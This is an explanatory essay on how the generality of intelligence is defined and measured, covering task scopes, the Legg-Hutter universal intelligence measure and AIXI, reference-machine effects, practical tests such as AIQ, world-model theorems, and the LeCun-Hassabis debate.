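# How to Define and Measure the Generality of Intelligence in Learning Agents

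## What does it mean to call an intelligence general?

The generality of an agent's intelligence is the range of tasks that the agent, whether a person, an animal or a machine, can perform or learn to perform. Since the first intelligence tests of the early twentieth century, psychologists have argued about whether a single mental ability contributes to everything a person does or people have many separate abilities. Computer scientists adopted the word "general" to distinguish the machines they hoped to build from the programs they had, which might play chess superbly and do nothing else. The phrase "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), which Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel popularised, now appears in company plans, forecasts and policy debates.

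General intelligence has no agreed definition. One common definition describes AGI as a system that can do any intellectual task a human can. Majumdar (2026) objects in *The Relativity of AGI* that this leaves open what a task is, what ability is, what resources the system may use and how much failure is acceptable. Fixing the meanings of a few terms makes those gaps easier to see.

### The basic terms

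An *agent* is anything that receives observations and acts, and whose success at some goal an observer can score. The *environment* is whatever responds to the agent's actions with new observations and rewards. Legg and Hutter (2007) arrived at this picture in *Universal Intelligence* by asking what psychologists' definitions of intelligence had in common. They insisted on a goal because an agent without one might be intelligent in some abstract sense, but nobody could observe that intelligence.

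A *task* is a goal in an environment, with a rule for scoring success. Majumdar writes it as a pair, $\tau = (E, U)$, where $E$ is the environment and $U$ is a function that assigns a number to the full record of the agent's interaction with $E$. One environment can therefore have many tasks. For example, an agent playing a strong chess program has one task if it gets a point for checkmate and another if it gets a point for every move it survives, and the best strategies for the two differ. Majumdar also attaches a budget of computation, memory, practice examples, time and outside tools, since an agent that fails within an hour may succeed within a week. The *scope* is the set of tasks an evaluator uses to judge the agent.

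A *prior*, or inductive bias, is what a learner assumes about a task before it sees any data from it. An infant who watches a ball roll behind a sofa and looks for it at the other end assumes that objects continue to exist when out of sight. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) considers this assumption innate and argues that such priors give people their ability to learn rather than limiting it. But priors also make intelligence harder to measure. A programmer who writes a full chess strategy into a machine gives it a prior so strong that it has nothing left to learn, so its victories are evidence of the programmer's intelligence.

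That is one reason to distinguish performing a task from learning it. Legg and Hutter ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult, given that the child learns new things quickly but the adult can already do far more. They treat this as a disagreement about whether an agent must succeed at a task immediately, after a short period of learning, or only eventually. Neither extreme satisfies them, because immediate success may reflect only experience, and success in the very long run may require only trying a vast number of solutions until one works. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, also sees a problem with emphasizing learning. If intelligence is efficiency of learning, and children learn better than adults, then people become less intelligent as they grow up, which conflicts with what people mean by the word.

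### Three agents and four tasks

Suppose three agents, P, Q and R, face the same four tasks, each scored out of 100. P and Q are fixed programs that don't improve with practice. R can learn, and it scores 80 on any one of the tasks after practicing that task for ten hours.

| Agent | Chess | Translation | Bookkeeping | Cooking | Average | After ten hours' practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 100 | 100 | 10 | 10 | 55 | no change |
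| Q | 55 | 55 | 55 | 55 | 55 | no change |
| R | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 on the practised task |

P and Q have the same average, but most people would hesitate to call them equally general. They differ in *breadth*, the number of kinds of task within the scope that an agent performs above a set level. With a pass mark of 50, Q passes four tasks, P two and R none. But breadth depends heavily on the pass mark. If it rises to 60, P becomes the broadest of the three because Q fails every task, and if it drops to 15, R draws level with Q.

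Even with the pass mark settled, breadth comes in degrees. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria for AI systems, describes how Morris and colleagues sorted systems into "narrow" and "general", and how Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to this binary and proposed five levels. The highest level covers the full range of human cognitive tasks.

*Evenness* is how little an agent's performance varies from task to task. P's scores all lie 45 points from its average, while Q's and R's do not vary at all, so before any practice R, the weakest agent, is as even as Q. Evenness and average performance therefore have to be measured separately. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) similarly gives the same generality value to an agent that is perfect up to difficulty 5 and one that is perfect only up to difficulty 2. Its measure compares scores only among problems of equal difficulty,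 which is sensible because every agent fails somewhere as tasks get harder. If bookkeeping and cooking were much harder than chess and translation, P's low scores on them would not be a sign of narrowness.

*Adaptability* is how wide a range of new tasks an agent can learn, and how quickly. R ranks first here by a wide margin. Forty hours of practice would raise its score to 80 on all four tasks, provided that learning each new skill leaves the old ones intact, and it would then beat P and Q on average. A single test session would miss this and rank R last. Legg and Hutter call such a session a static test, and most standard intelligence tests are static. In a dynamic test, the tester gives feedback after each attempt and watches how the subject adjusts. This costs more and gives the tester more room to bias the result, though Legg and Hutter suggest that the tester's part could be automated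 when the subject is a machine.

The scores cannot settle which agent is the most general, because the answer depends on what someone needs the agent to do. Chen describes part of the difficulty as a dilemma between solving many problems and solving a few of them optimally, which is the choice between Q and P. Someone who needs all four tasks done passably would choose Q. Someone who expects a fifth task of an unforeseen kind has reason to choose R, although R's record on these four tasks does not guarantee anything about the fifth.

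Q's similar scores could also come from four unrelated, mediocre programs combined into one system. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) raises this as a weakness of every definition that counts tasks, because a very large collection of narrow capabilities can come close to meeting such a definition without having what it was meant to capture.

In a fourth, statistical sense, "general" describes a population rather than a single agent. The *g* factor accounts for the positive correlations between different ability tests, and no one could identify such a factor from P's scores alone.

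### A map of the definitions

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, gathered about seventy definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers. Many of them treat breadth or adaptability as part of intelligence itself. The psychologist Woodrow called intelligence "the capacity to acquire capacity". The AI researcher Hassan Masum equated it with doing well at a broad range of tasks, and Peter Voss with the ability to learn anything. Others, such as Marvin Minsky's "ability to solve hard problems", do not mention range. Legg and Hutter found that three features recur: an agent interacting with an environment, success at some goal, and adaptation to different goals and environments. They combined these into a definition that later writers often quote: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Chollet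 observes that this definition joins two ideas that most others keep separate, which are skill at tasks, and generality and adaptation.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues, 2026) makes that division one of two axes. The first axis separates AI that can do tasks out of the box from AI that can learn to do them. The second is scope, which has four levels: anything, anything important, anything humans can do, and anything important that humans can do. Going by their wording, several well-known definitions fit on these axes as follows.

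| Scope | The agent can do it | The agent can learn to do it |
|---|---|---|
| Anything | Legg and Hutter | Woodrow; Voss |
| Anything important | | Goldfeder and colleagues |
| Anything humans can do | *A Definition of AGI* | Chollet |
| Anything important that humans can do | OpenAI's charter | |

Woodrow is in the top row only because he set no limit. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult as its standard, leaving out motor skills and economically valuable specialised know-how. OpenAI's charter makes economic value the whole test, defining AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A machine could meet either of these standards without meeting the other. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of how forecasters define their target,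 criticises OpenAI's wording for not settling which tasks qualify or what "most" means. Goldfeder and colleagues propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which can learn to exceed humans at anything humans do and can also learn useful tasks outside the human range, though they admit that they have not defined "useful".

The two middle steps of the scope axis overlap, but neither contains the other, because some important tasks are beyond any human and many tasks that humans can do are unimportant.

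The distinction between what an agent can do and what it can learn is also unclear. Goldfeder and colleagues read Legg and Hutter as caring more about ability than adaptability, but Legg and Hutter say that learning is implicit in their definition, since an agent needs it to succeed in a wide range of environments. A stricter definition that forecasters use, "top human-expert dominating AI", covers virtually all cognitive tasks and explicitly includes learning new skills among them, so it fits both categories. "Learning" also needs a definition. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* raises the question of whether a language model learns when it picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt, or only when further training changes the model.

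The map's doing-learning axis separates R from P and Q. Neither axis separates P from Q, because the map shows which tasks count but not how evenly an agent performs across them. The map also deliberately omits consciousness. Goldfeder and colleagues set aside the view that a machine without subjective experience only simulates intelligence, arguing that this view gives engineers no test they could fail.

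Researchers and engineers haven't settled on one definition either. Chen cites a 2018 survey in which they rated nine definitions. The most popular was Pei Wang's, which defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources, and 56% of respondents agreed with it.

### Whether the word needs a scope

Goldfeder and colleagues find fault with every rival definition they examine, and much of their case is a dilemma about scope. If the scope is literally anything computable, no agent with finite resources can be strong across all of it. If the scope is anything less, such as the tasks humans can do, then the agent is good at a selection of tasks, and to call it general is a contradiction in terms. (LeCun and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, have quarrelled in public over whether this disqualifies human beings.)

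Majumdar reaches a similar fork from the theory of computation. An unrestricted set of tasks includes problems that no algorithm can decide. Restrict the set until success becomes possible, and the restriction "carries all the substantive content". He does not give up the word, however. On his account a claim of generality with no stated scope is undefined rather than false, and the remedy is to state the scope, the weight of each task in it, the scoring rule and the budget. An agent $A$ with budget $B$ then has the score

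$$\mathcal{G}_{\mu}(A;B) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \mu}[\Pi(\tau, A; B)],$$

where $\mu$ gives the probability of meeting each task $\tau$, and $\Pi$ is how well the agent does on it. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) also defines generality as an average of this sort, and points out that the definition assumes no single trait of intelligence behind the scores.

The weights matter as much as the list of tasks, because whoever chooses them can determine which agent scores higher. If chess and translation each make up 40% of what the agents meet, P averages 82 and Q averages 55. If bookkeeping and cooking each make up 40% instead, P's average falls to 28 and Q's stays at 55. Majumdar's alternative measure, the highest score an agent reaches on at least a given share of tasks, also changes with the weights, and it depends on the share chosen. With equal weights and a share of one half, P gets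 100 and Q gets 55, but with a share of three quarters P gets 10.

*Extended Intelligence* (2022) concludes, more harshly, that a fixed set of tasks with fixed weights defines just one more task, which is to get the highest total on that set. Experiments must then determine whether a high total goes with success on anything else. This objection seems right for a single summary number but is less convincing for a full list of scores. P and Q do equally well at the "one task" of maximising the unweighted average, yet they differ in breadth and evenness, so a claim tied to a scope can give information that the total leaves out.

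Chollet accepts that human intelligence is limited in scope but still calls it general. He compares it with physical fitness. Human bodies evolved for running on the savanna, yet people use them to climb Everest and swim across lakes. Those bodies are unsuited to the surface of Venus, but it is still useful to call a person "fit". Human cognition, he argues, is "general" in a similarly limited sense, because it handles a far wider range of tasks than the one that shaped it. Goldfeder and colleagues quote this concession as an admission of inconsistency, which seems too quick. People call a hospital general without expecting it to treat every conceivable patient. But they roughly agree on what a hospital is for, and there is no such agreement about which tasks a mind should be able to handle. It therefore remains open whether "general" needs a stated scope or could cover every possible task,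 and, if it does need one, whether the word still describes the agent or only the preferences of whoever chose the tasks.

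## Can generality be defined over every possible environment?

If a definition of generality covered every possible environment, nobody would have to choose the tasks. Legg and Hutter proposed such a definition, called *universal intelligence*. It is a formula based on their informal definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, where "wide" means every environment that a computer could in principle simulate.

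### Building the measure

In the formal model, the agent and the environment take turns, and every reward lies between 0 and 1. The agent, $\pi$, is any rule that gives probabilities for the next action based on everything that has happened so far. The environment, $\mu$, is a rule of the same kind for the next observation and reward. In one example, somebody tosses two coins, and the agent guesses the number of heads and keeps the coins if it is right. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time, but if the coins are biased, an agent that keeps count of past results can do better. Legg and Hutter could not assume that every agent understands language, so an agent has to work out its goal from the rewards, as a dog does from treats.

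The next step is to give the agent a single number for its success in one environment. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per cycle, while another spends 80 cycles exploring at 0.2 and earns 1.0 per cycle from then on. After 100 cycles the quick agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 cycles the explorer leads by 936 to about 900. A common solution is to discount later rewards at a fixed rate, but then the choice of rate decides the winner. A fixed rate also limits how far ahead it pays to plan. If each reward is worth 95% of the one before it, looking more than about 20 cycles ahead gains almost nothing. Legg and Hutter instead admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. An agent's value in such an environment is its expected total reward:

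$$V_\mu^\pi = \mathbb{E}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{\infty} r_i\right) \le 1$$

The set $E$ contains only environments that are computable and have bounded reward. It cannot include every conceivable environment, because most probability rules have no finite description, so no computer could run a test in environments that follow them. Environments in $E$ can still be random, since a program can state the odds of a coin toss even though it cannot predict the result. Legg and Hutter also argue that all known laws of physics are computable.

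The environments in $E$ cannot all have the same positive weight, because $E$ is infinite and the weights would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter use Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data, to decide which environments count for more. Someone who sees the series 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10, although a fourth-degree polynomial also fits the series and gives 58. Intelligence tests mark 10 as correct, so they already reward the use of Occam's razor.

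The measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, $K$, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces an object on a chosen computer, the *reference machine*. A trillion zeros have low complexity because a short loop prints them, while a long, irregular string usually has no program much shorter than itself. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so an environment with a complexity of 10 bits has a weight of $2^{-10}$, or 1/1024. The universal intelligence of an agent is its value in each environment, multiplied by that environment's weight and added up:

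$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

An environment's complexity is different from its difficulty. For example, an environment with an intricate structure is complex but trivially easy if it gives full reward whatever the agent does. The weights depend on complexity because the aim is to reward agents for expecting simple explanations, even when those explanations turn out to be wrong. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, a questioner points to twenty banknotes one at a time, and a player who answers "yes" gets the note. On the thirteenth note, the questioner shoots anyone who says "yes". A less intelligent player who never noticed the pattern might survive by giving a different answer, but "yes" was still the intelligent answer.

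*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the wide range of environments but rejects Occam's razor as a justification for the weights. Weights with a finite total must approach zero along any infinite list of environments, which partly supports Legg and Hutter's weighting, but this requirement does not determine which environments get the most weight.

### Why AIXI comes first

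The formula ranks some simple agents in a sensible order. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores close to zero because chess is a single, fairly complex environment and Deep Blue can do nothing else. A crude learning program that records which actions have paid off in which situations scores higher because it can exploit regularities in many environments. Remembering more steps, or planning one step further ahead, raises the score again. Legg and Hutter reached this ranking by argument rather than by experiment, and they do not know where a human would rank. They suggest that people might not score far above some learning algorithms, because much of the brain is set up for human senses.

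In the terms of the previous section, $\Upsilon$ is a weighted average over the largest scope anyone could test. It includes adaptability, because an agent loses reward while it finds out which environment it is in. Two agents as different as P and Q can have the same total, so $\Upsilon$ does not include evenness.

AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had described earlier, has the highest possible score. It starts with the weights $2^{-K(\mu)}$ as its degrees of belief about which environment it is in. After each observation, it shifts belief towards the environments that made that observation likely. It then considers every possible future and chooses the action with the highest expected reward, averaged over all environments and weighted by its current beliefs. Universal intelligence averages expected reward using the same starting weights, so AIXI comes first by construction, and its top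 score is not evidence that the measure captures intelligence. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that they derived the measure from an ordering of agents that Hutter had built to reflect AIXI's equations.

The idea is still used as a notional scale. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) places artificial general intelligence and superintelligence on a continuum of Legg-Hutter scores that ends with AIXI, but doesn't specify the score needed for either.

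### A weight that nobody can compute

No program can compute $K$ for every object. Finding the shortest program that produces an object would mean running all the shorter programs, but some of them never stop, and no general procedure can identify those in advance (the halting problem). So nobody can calculate an exact universal intelligence score or build AIXI.

Legg and Hutter reply that a definition is not a test, and they compare intelligence with randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity, although nobody can check a sequence for every possible regularity. If they defined randomness as passing a fixed list of tests, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all.

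This seems a fair defence of the definition as an ideal. In practice, however, every reported score must come from a substitute for the full sum, and the substitute again limits the scope. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025), which studies energy efficiency, replaces the infinite sum with a finite list of tasks, which somebody has to choose, and a weight for each. This is essentially Majumdar's score.

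### Two machines, two winners

Even if $K$ were computable, it would depend on the reference machine. Any universal computer can run another's programs with a translator program, so changing the machine alters $K$ by at most the length of a translator. A few hundred bits are negligible for a string whose complexity is a million bits, but universal intelligence weights each environment by $2^{-K}$, so a difference of $c$ bits changes a weight by a factor of $2^c$. The simplest environments have the greatest weights, and a few bits are a large part of their complexity.

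Suppose there are only two environments, A and B. On machine 1, the shortest program for A is 1 bit long and the shortest for B is 10 bits long. On machine 2, these lengths are swapped. One specialist agent earns the full reward of 1 in A and nothing in B, another earns 1 in B and nothing in A, and an all-rounder earns 0.6 in each.

| Agent | Score on machine 1 | Score on machine 2 |
|---|---|---|
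| Specialist in A | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| Specialist in B | 0.001 | 0.5 |
| All-rounder | 0.301 | 0.301 |

The two specialists swap ranks, with one's score rising by a factor of 512 and the other's falling by the same factor, although neither agent has changed. The all-rounder keeps the same score but never ranks first, because each machine gives almost all the weight to one environment.

Legg and Hutter concede that the relative intelligence of agents can change with the reference machine. They expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine is simple. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that the effect can be severe. They used a version of the measure with discounted rewards and looked for the worst reference machines they could construct.

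Leike and Hutter's main construction begins with any computable policy, such as doing nothing. They define an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy and gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from it. They then choose a reference machine that gives this environment nearly all the weight. An AIXI with these starting beliefs, which they call a dogmatic prior, follows the policy for as long as it expects doing so to yield more than some tiny amount of reward. It never discovers that the penalty doesn't exist, because while it follows the policy, it gets the same observations whether or not there is a penalty.

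An AIXI built for one machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when measured with another. For any AIXI, there is a machine on which it scores almost 0 while other agents score almost 1. The proof uses a machine that gives most of the weight to an environment where that AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever. Any computable policy, including doing nothing, comes arbitrarily close to the top score on some machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that the score is "entirely subjective" and that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence.

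One might try to drop the weights and keep only the environments. An agent would then count as better than another if it did at least as well in every environment and strictly better in at least one. Leike and Hutter proved that no agent is better than any other in this sense. Suppose a rival does better than an agent somewhere. There is then a computable environment that leads both of them to a point where they act differently, and from there pays the agent full reward and the rival nothing. Without weights, then, the set of all computable environments produces no ranking. (The weights are also why the no-free-lunch theorems, which average uniformly over all problems, do not apply to universal intelligence.)

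These proofs show that bad machines exist. Leike and Hutter call the machines in their constructions unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory criterion for a natural one. Markus Müller tried to rank machines by how easily they simulate one another, but the calculation has no stable solution. Requiring short translators between the chosen machine and some standard machine doesn't solve the problem either. A ten-bit translator is enough to run the ordinary machine on a dogmatic one whose agent obeys whenever it expects more than a thousandth of the maximum reward. Someone would also have to choose the standard machine.

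*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026), which is about prediction rather than intelligence scores, suggests that people agree on a "Schelling point" machine, one that everyone would expect everyone else to choose. This would make scores comparable, as agreeing on the metre did for lengths. But changing the reference machine can change which agent is more intelligent, whereas changing from metres to feet never changes which of two people is taller. Universal intelligence covers every computable environment, but its definition doesn't determine which of them matter. Someone has to decide that separately, as an evaluator does when picking a list of tasks.

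### Whether thinking time should count

The score depends only on what an agent does, so an agent that looks up its answers in an astronomically large table scores the same as one that reasons its way to the same answers. Legg and Hutter accept this, and consider it "either superfluous, or wrong" to mention limited resources in a definition of intelligence. They argue that the condition adds nothing if every possible agent has limited resources anyway, and that it would be odd to deny that machines were intelligent because they used a newly discovered, vastly more powerful way of computing. They also argue that no one would call a rat with human abilities more intelligent than a human because its brain is smaller. They treat intelligence per unit of computation as a separate quantity, which engineers have good reason to improve.

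Pei Wang defines intelligence as adapting with insufficient knowledge and resources. By this definition, an agent that could examine every possibility would not need intelligence. A doctor in an emergency has to act before all the test results are in and without time to consider every diagnosis, and much of what people would call the doctor's intelligence is the skill of deciding well under those conditions. AIXI considers every computable environment and every possible future before each action, so it never faces the shortage that Wang's definition requires.

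Legg and Hutter seem too quick to call the condition superfluous, because in their own framework the environment waits for the agent's reply however long it takes. Unless someone adds a limit on computation, a driver that needs a minute to decide whether to brake gets the same score as one that needs a tenth of a second. The rat example is more convincing, but it only counts against dividing ability by brain size, not against giving every agent the same time limit, as Majumdar's budget does. Chollet's skill-acquisition efficiency also penalizes agents for what they use, though it counts experience and priors rather than computing time.

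Theorists can add such limits formally. Hutter's AIXI*tl*, a bounded version of AIXI, considers only programs up to a set length and gives them a set amount of computing time per cycle. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) uses similar limits in a theory of computational depth, and keeps the reference machine that measures description length separate from the system whose work the theory counts. This separation would also be useful in a measure of intelligence, because an environment with a short description can require very different amounts of work from two agents.

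### From formula to test

Tests based on these ideas predate universal intelligence. In José Hernández-Orallo's C-test, from the late 1990s, test-takers continue letter sequences such as a, d, g, j (the answer is m). The difficulty of each sequence is rated by a computable variant of $K$ that also counts running time. Legg and Hutter object that the C-test requires only prediction, not action. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) proposes a C-test that uses large language models as its reference.

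In 2010 Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe proposed an interactive test in *Measuring universal intelligence: Towards an anytime intelligence test*. In computer science, an "anytime" procedure can be stopped at any moment with a usable answer, and gives a better one if it runs longer. According to *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011), the test was meant to measure people, robots, animals and even extraterrestrials without favouring humans. The tester draws a random sample of environments instead of attempting the infinite sum. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also suggested balancing the rewards so that an agent acting at random scores zero.

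Legg and Veness built their own test, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ), around a way of avoiding $K$ altogether. If a computer chooses each bit of a program at random, every additional bit makes a particular program half as likely. Short programs therefore turn up more often by themselves, in the proportions that Occam's razor calls for, and the tester only has to average the rewards:

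$$\hat{\Upsilon}(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat{V}_{p_i}^{\pi}$$

Here $p_1, \dots, p_N$ are the sampled programs and $\hat{V}_{p_i}^{\pi}$ is the agent's reward from one trial in the environment that $p_i$ produces. The weights differ slightly from those of the original because an environment's chance of selection includes contributions from every program that produces it, not only the shortest one.

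The reference machine runs BF, a programming language with eight symbols, to which Legg and Veness added an instruction for generating random values. They discarded programs that took more than 1,000 steps in a cycle, because a program that runs too long is as impractical for testing as one that never stops. One bit of each program determines whether the rewards change sign, so random behaviour has an expected score of zero. Legg and Veness also replaced the bound on total reward with episodes of a fixed length.

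Legg and Veness tested six kinds of agent, most of them on 10,000 sampled programs. In episodes of 100,000 cycles, the random agent came last, followed by an agent that tracked only the average reward for each action. Three versions of Q-learning, a standard method that estimates how much each action is worth in each situation, did better, and MC-AIXI, a computable approximation to AIXI, came first. They had expected this order. In shorter episodes, all the learning agents scored lower and MC-AIXI no longer came first, apparently because its more complex model of the environment takes longer to learn. The choice of episode length can therefore also affect which agent seems more intelligent.

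The results stayed qualitatively the same when Legg and Veness changed the number of symbols on the machine's tape or swapped the order of observation and reward. That is encouraging, but these are small modifications of a single machine, much smaller changes than the reversal of code lengths in the two-environment example. Legg and Veness call the experiment one data point and accept that no experiment can prove a test of intelligence correct. They also looked through some of the environments and could not understand many of those whose programs were about 30 symbols long.

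That experiment tested only programs, but in 2011 Javier Insa-Cabrera, working with Dowe, Hernández-Orallo and others, compared people with a simple Q-learning program. Their environments had three, six or nine states with random connections, and rewards and punishments moved among the states along a fixed random path. People did no better than the program. Legg and Veness suspect that algorithms are better suited than people to these simple random patterns. If they are right, the result reflects the experimenters' choice of environments more than the generality of human intelligence. The choice of reference machine raises the same difficulty in theory.

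### One environment, every goal

Another way to define generality formally is to keep the environment fixed and vary the goals. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach to answer an old question in AI, whether an agent can be flexible without having learned how its world works.

Their environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent can see which state it is in, it can get from any state to any other, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another never changes. The simplest goals are to be in a certain state now, at the next step or eventually. Longer goals put these in sequence, and a goal may also allow alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot may meet its goal either by carrying out a series of repairs or by finding an engineer and reporting the fault. The *depth* of a goal is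 the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

Richens and colleagues define a general agent by two numbers, a maximum depth $n$ and a failure rate $\delta$. For every goal $\psi$ of depth up to $n$, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best that any agent could achieve:

$$P(\psi \mid \pi) \ge (1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi'} P(\psi \mid \pi')$$

With $\delta = 0.1$, an agent has to succeed at least 90% of the time at a goal that the best possible agent always achieves, but only 9% of the time at a goal that the best agent achieves 10% of the time.

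Their theorem is that anyone who can observe how such an agent responds to different goals can work out the environment's transition probabilities. If $p$ is the true probability that an action in one state leads to another particular state, the estimate $\hat{p}$ satisfies

$$|\hat{p}-p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For $p = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most about 0.24 when $n$ is 11 and about 0.07 when $n$ is 101. An agent that can meet longer goals must therefore encode a more accurate model of its world in its behaviour.

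The proof treats the agent's choices as bets. Suppose the agent will try an action 20 times and must bet on whether the action will lead to a certain state at most $k$ times or more than $k$ times. The goal requires a different first move for each bet, so the agent's first move shows which one it chose. The observer repeats the question with increasing values of $k$. If the agent switches from "more than" to "at most" at around 7, the action must lead to that state about 35% of the time. The observer can't estimate this probability from goals that concern only the next step, and Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal for all such goals without a model of the transitions.

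They tested the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the definition for any failure rate below 100%. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. The link between flexibility and a world model thus seems to hold under weaker conditions than the theorem assumes. But the definition also seems very strict, since no agent met it even in an environment this small.

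The theorem assumes that the agent sees the whole state and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions, provided that $\delta$ is below one half. Otherwise, an agent could choose between the two bets by tossing a coin, and its choices would reveal nothing. For agents that do not act at random, the paper also obtains an error that shrinks faster, using a much smaller set of goals, each with only two alternatives.

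Cifuentes points out that the extension to hidden states is odd because its goals refer to states the agent may be unable to see, so the agent can achieve a goal without knowing it. After the first move, the best policy for the goals in the proof is mostly to wander at random, which works only because the agent has unlimited time. Cifuentes warns that the result might not hold if the agent were penalized for delay.

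Richens and colleagues also use "world model" narrowly, to mean a set of transition probabilities that an observer can extract from the agent's behaviour. They do not claim that the agent uses these probabilities to plan. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers apply the term to anything from video generators to learned simulators.

As a definition of generality, their proposal needs no reference machine because it has no weights. The agent must reach the standard on every goal up to the chosen depth, so excelling at some goals cannot make up for failing at others, as it can under universal intelligence. But the definition covers only a single world. An agent that could visit the rooms of one small maze in any order would count as general, even if it were helpless in another maze.

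Richens and colleagues combine their theorem with an earlier one by Richens and Tom Everitt and conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. The additional knowledge is causal. If two features of an environment always change together, an agent can plan well without knowing which causes the other, until it enters an environment where something stops them from changing together.

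## Does the number of unlearnable tasks show that no mind is general?

Yann LeCun, one of Goldfeder's co-authors, thinks that no mind is general under any definition. He argues that a brain could conceivably face so many more tasks than it could ever carry out that calling people general is absurd. Demis Hassabis thinks that LeCun misunderstands the word "general", and the two argued about it in public at the end of 2025.

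### The exchange of December 2025

LeCun said on the podcast *The Information Bottleneck* that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports his reasoning that people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, but human intelligence is highly specialised. "We think of ourselves as being general, but it's simply an illusion," he said, giving people's weakness at chess as an example.

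Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He called brains "extremely general". He accepted that any practical, finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kind of data it learns from, but he judged generality by what a system could learn in principle. He wrote that a general architecture, in the sense of a Turing machine (a mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory), could learn anything computable "given enough time and memory (and data)". He described human brains and AI foundation models as approximate Turing machines. He also acknowledged that people play chess imperfectly, but was more impressed that they had invented it with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

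LeCun answered that the disagreement was largely about vocabulary. He granted that a trained person with an endless supply of pens and paper could compute anything a Turing machine can, but he thought this person would be hopelessly inefficient at most problems. He compared this to neural networks with only two layers, which can in theory approximate almost any function but would need an impractical number of units for most interesting ones.

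Goldfeder and colleagues later defended the same position. They interpret Hassabis's "general intelligence" as the ability to adapt to any computable task given time and resources, and they deny that humans have either this ability or universal intelligence. They also say it is far from obvious that brains are even approximately equivalent to Turing machines, which is more cautious than LeCun's post.

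LeCun and Hassabis disagree less about the facts than the tone of their posts suggests. LeCun accepts that a person with unlimited resources could compute anything computable, and Hassabis accepts that a system with limited resources must specialise. They differ over which of these facts should decide whether the word "general" applies.

LeCun also suggests why people would fail to notice their own narrowness. Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence* quotes him at a summit in India: "We think we're general because we can only imagine problems we ourselves can understand." This would explain an illusion of generality, but it is not evidence that people have one. People can also describe many problems they cannot solve. LeCun's own examples at the summit, such as route planning and equation solving, are problems people understood well enough to program computers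 to solve.

### Counting the functions

LeCun's count is about vision. Roughly a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. He simplifies by treating each fibre as either on or off, and a visual task as a yes-or-no question about the pattern of active fibres, such as whether a cat is in view. A *function* here gives the answer to one such question, yes or no, for every possible pattern.

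One fibre has two patterns, on and off, and there are four functions: always yes, always no, yes only for on, and yes only for off. Two fibres have four patterns and 16 functions. Each additional fibre doubles the number of patterns and squares the number of functions, so $n$ fibres have $2^n$ patterns and $2^{2^n}$ functions. Ten fibres already allow about $10^{308}$ functions, while the observable universe contains only about $10^{80}$ atoms. For a million fibres, the numbers are

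$$2^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 10^{301{,}030}\ \text{patterns} \qquad \text{and} \qquad 2^{10^{301{,}030}}\ \text{functions}.$$

LeCun assumes the brain has $10^{14}$ synapses, the connections between neurons, and allows 32 bits to describe the strength of each, which makes $3.2 \times 10^{15}$ bits. Each bit can take two values, so the synapses have at most $2^{3.2 \times 10^{15}}$ different settings. Each setting makes the brain compute at most one function, so the brain can compute at most that many of the possible functions. Learning does not raise this limit, because it changes the settings, and the count already includes every setting.

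The two numbers are easier to compare by their exponents. The brain's exponent has 16 digits, while the exponent for all possible functions has 301,030 digits, so the brain's share of the functions is almost exactly zero.

This result would hold even if the estimates were badly wrong. Real nerve fibres carry more than an on-off signal, which only increases the number of patterns. Recording which neurons each synapse connects would multiply the number of bits by a small factor, and even a brain with a million times as many synapses would have an exponent of only 22 digits. The difficulty also extends beyond vision. A speaker on a panel at CBMM, MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines, described it as a "curse of dimensionality", in which a function with more than a few inputs may require exponentially many parameters to represent well.

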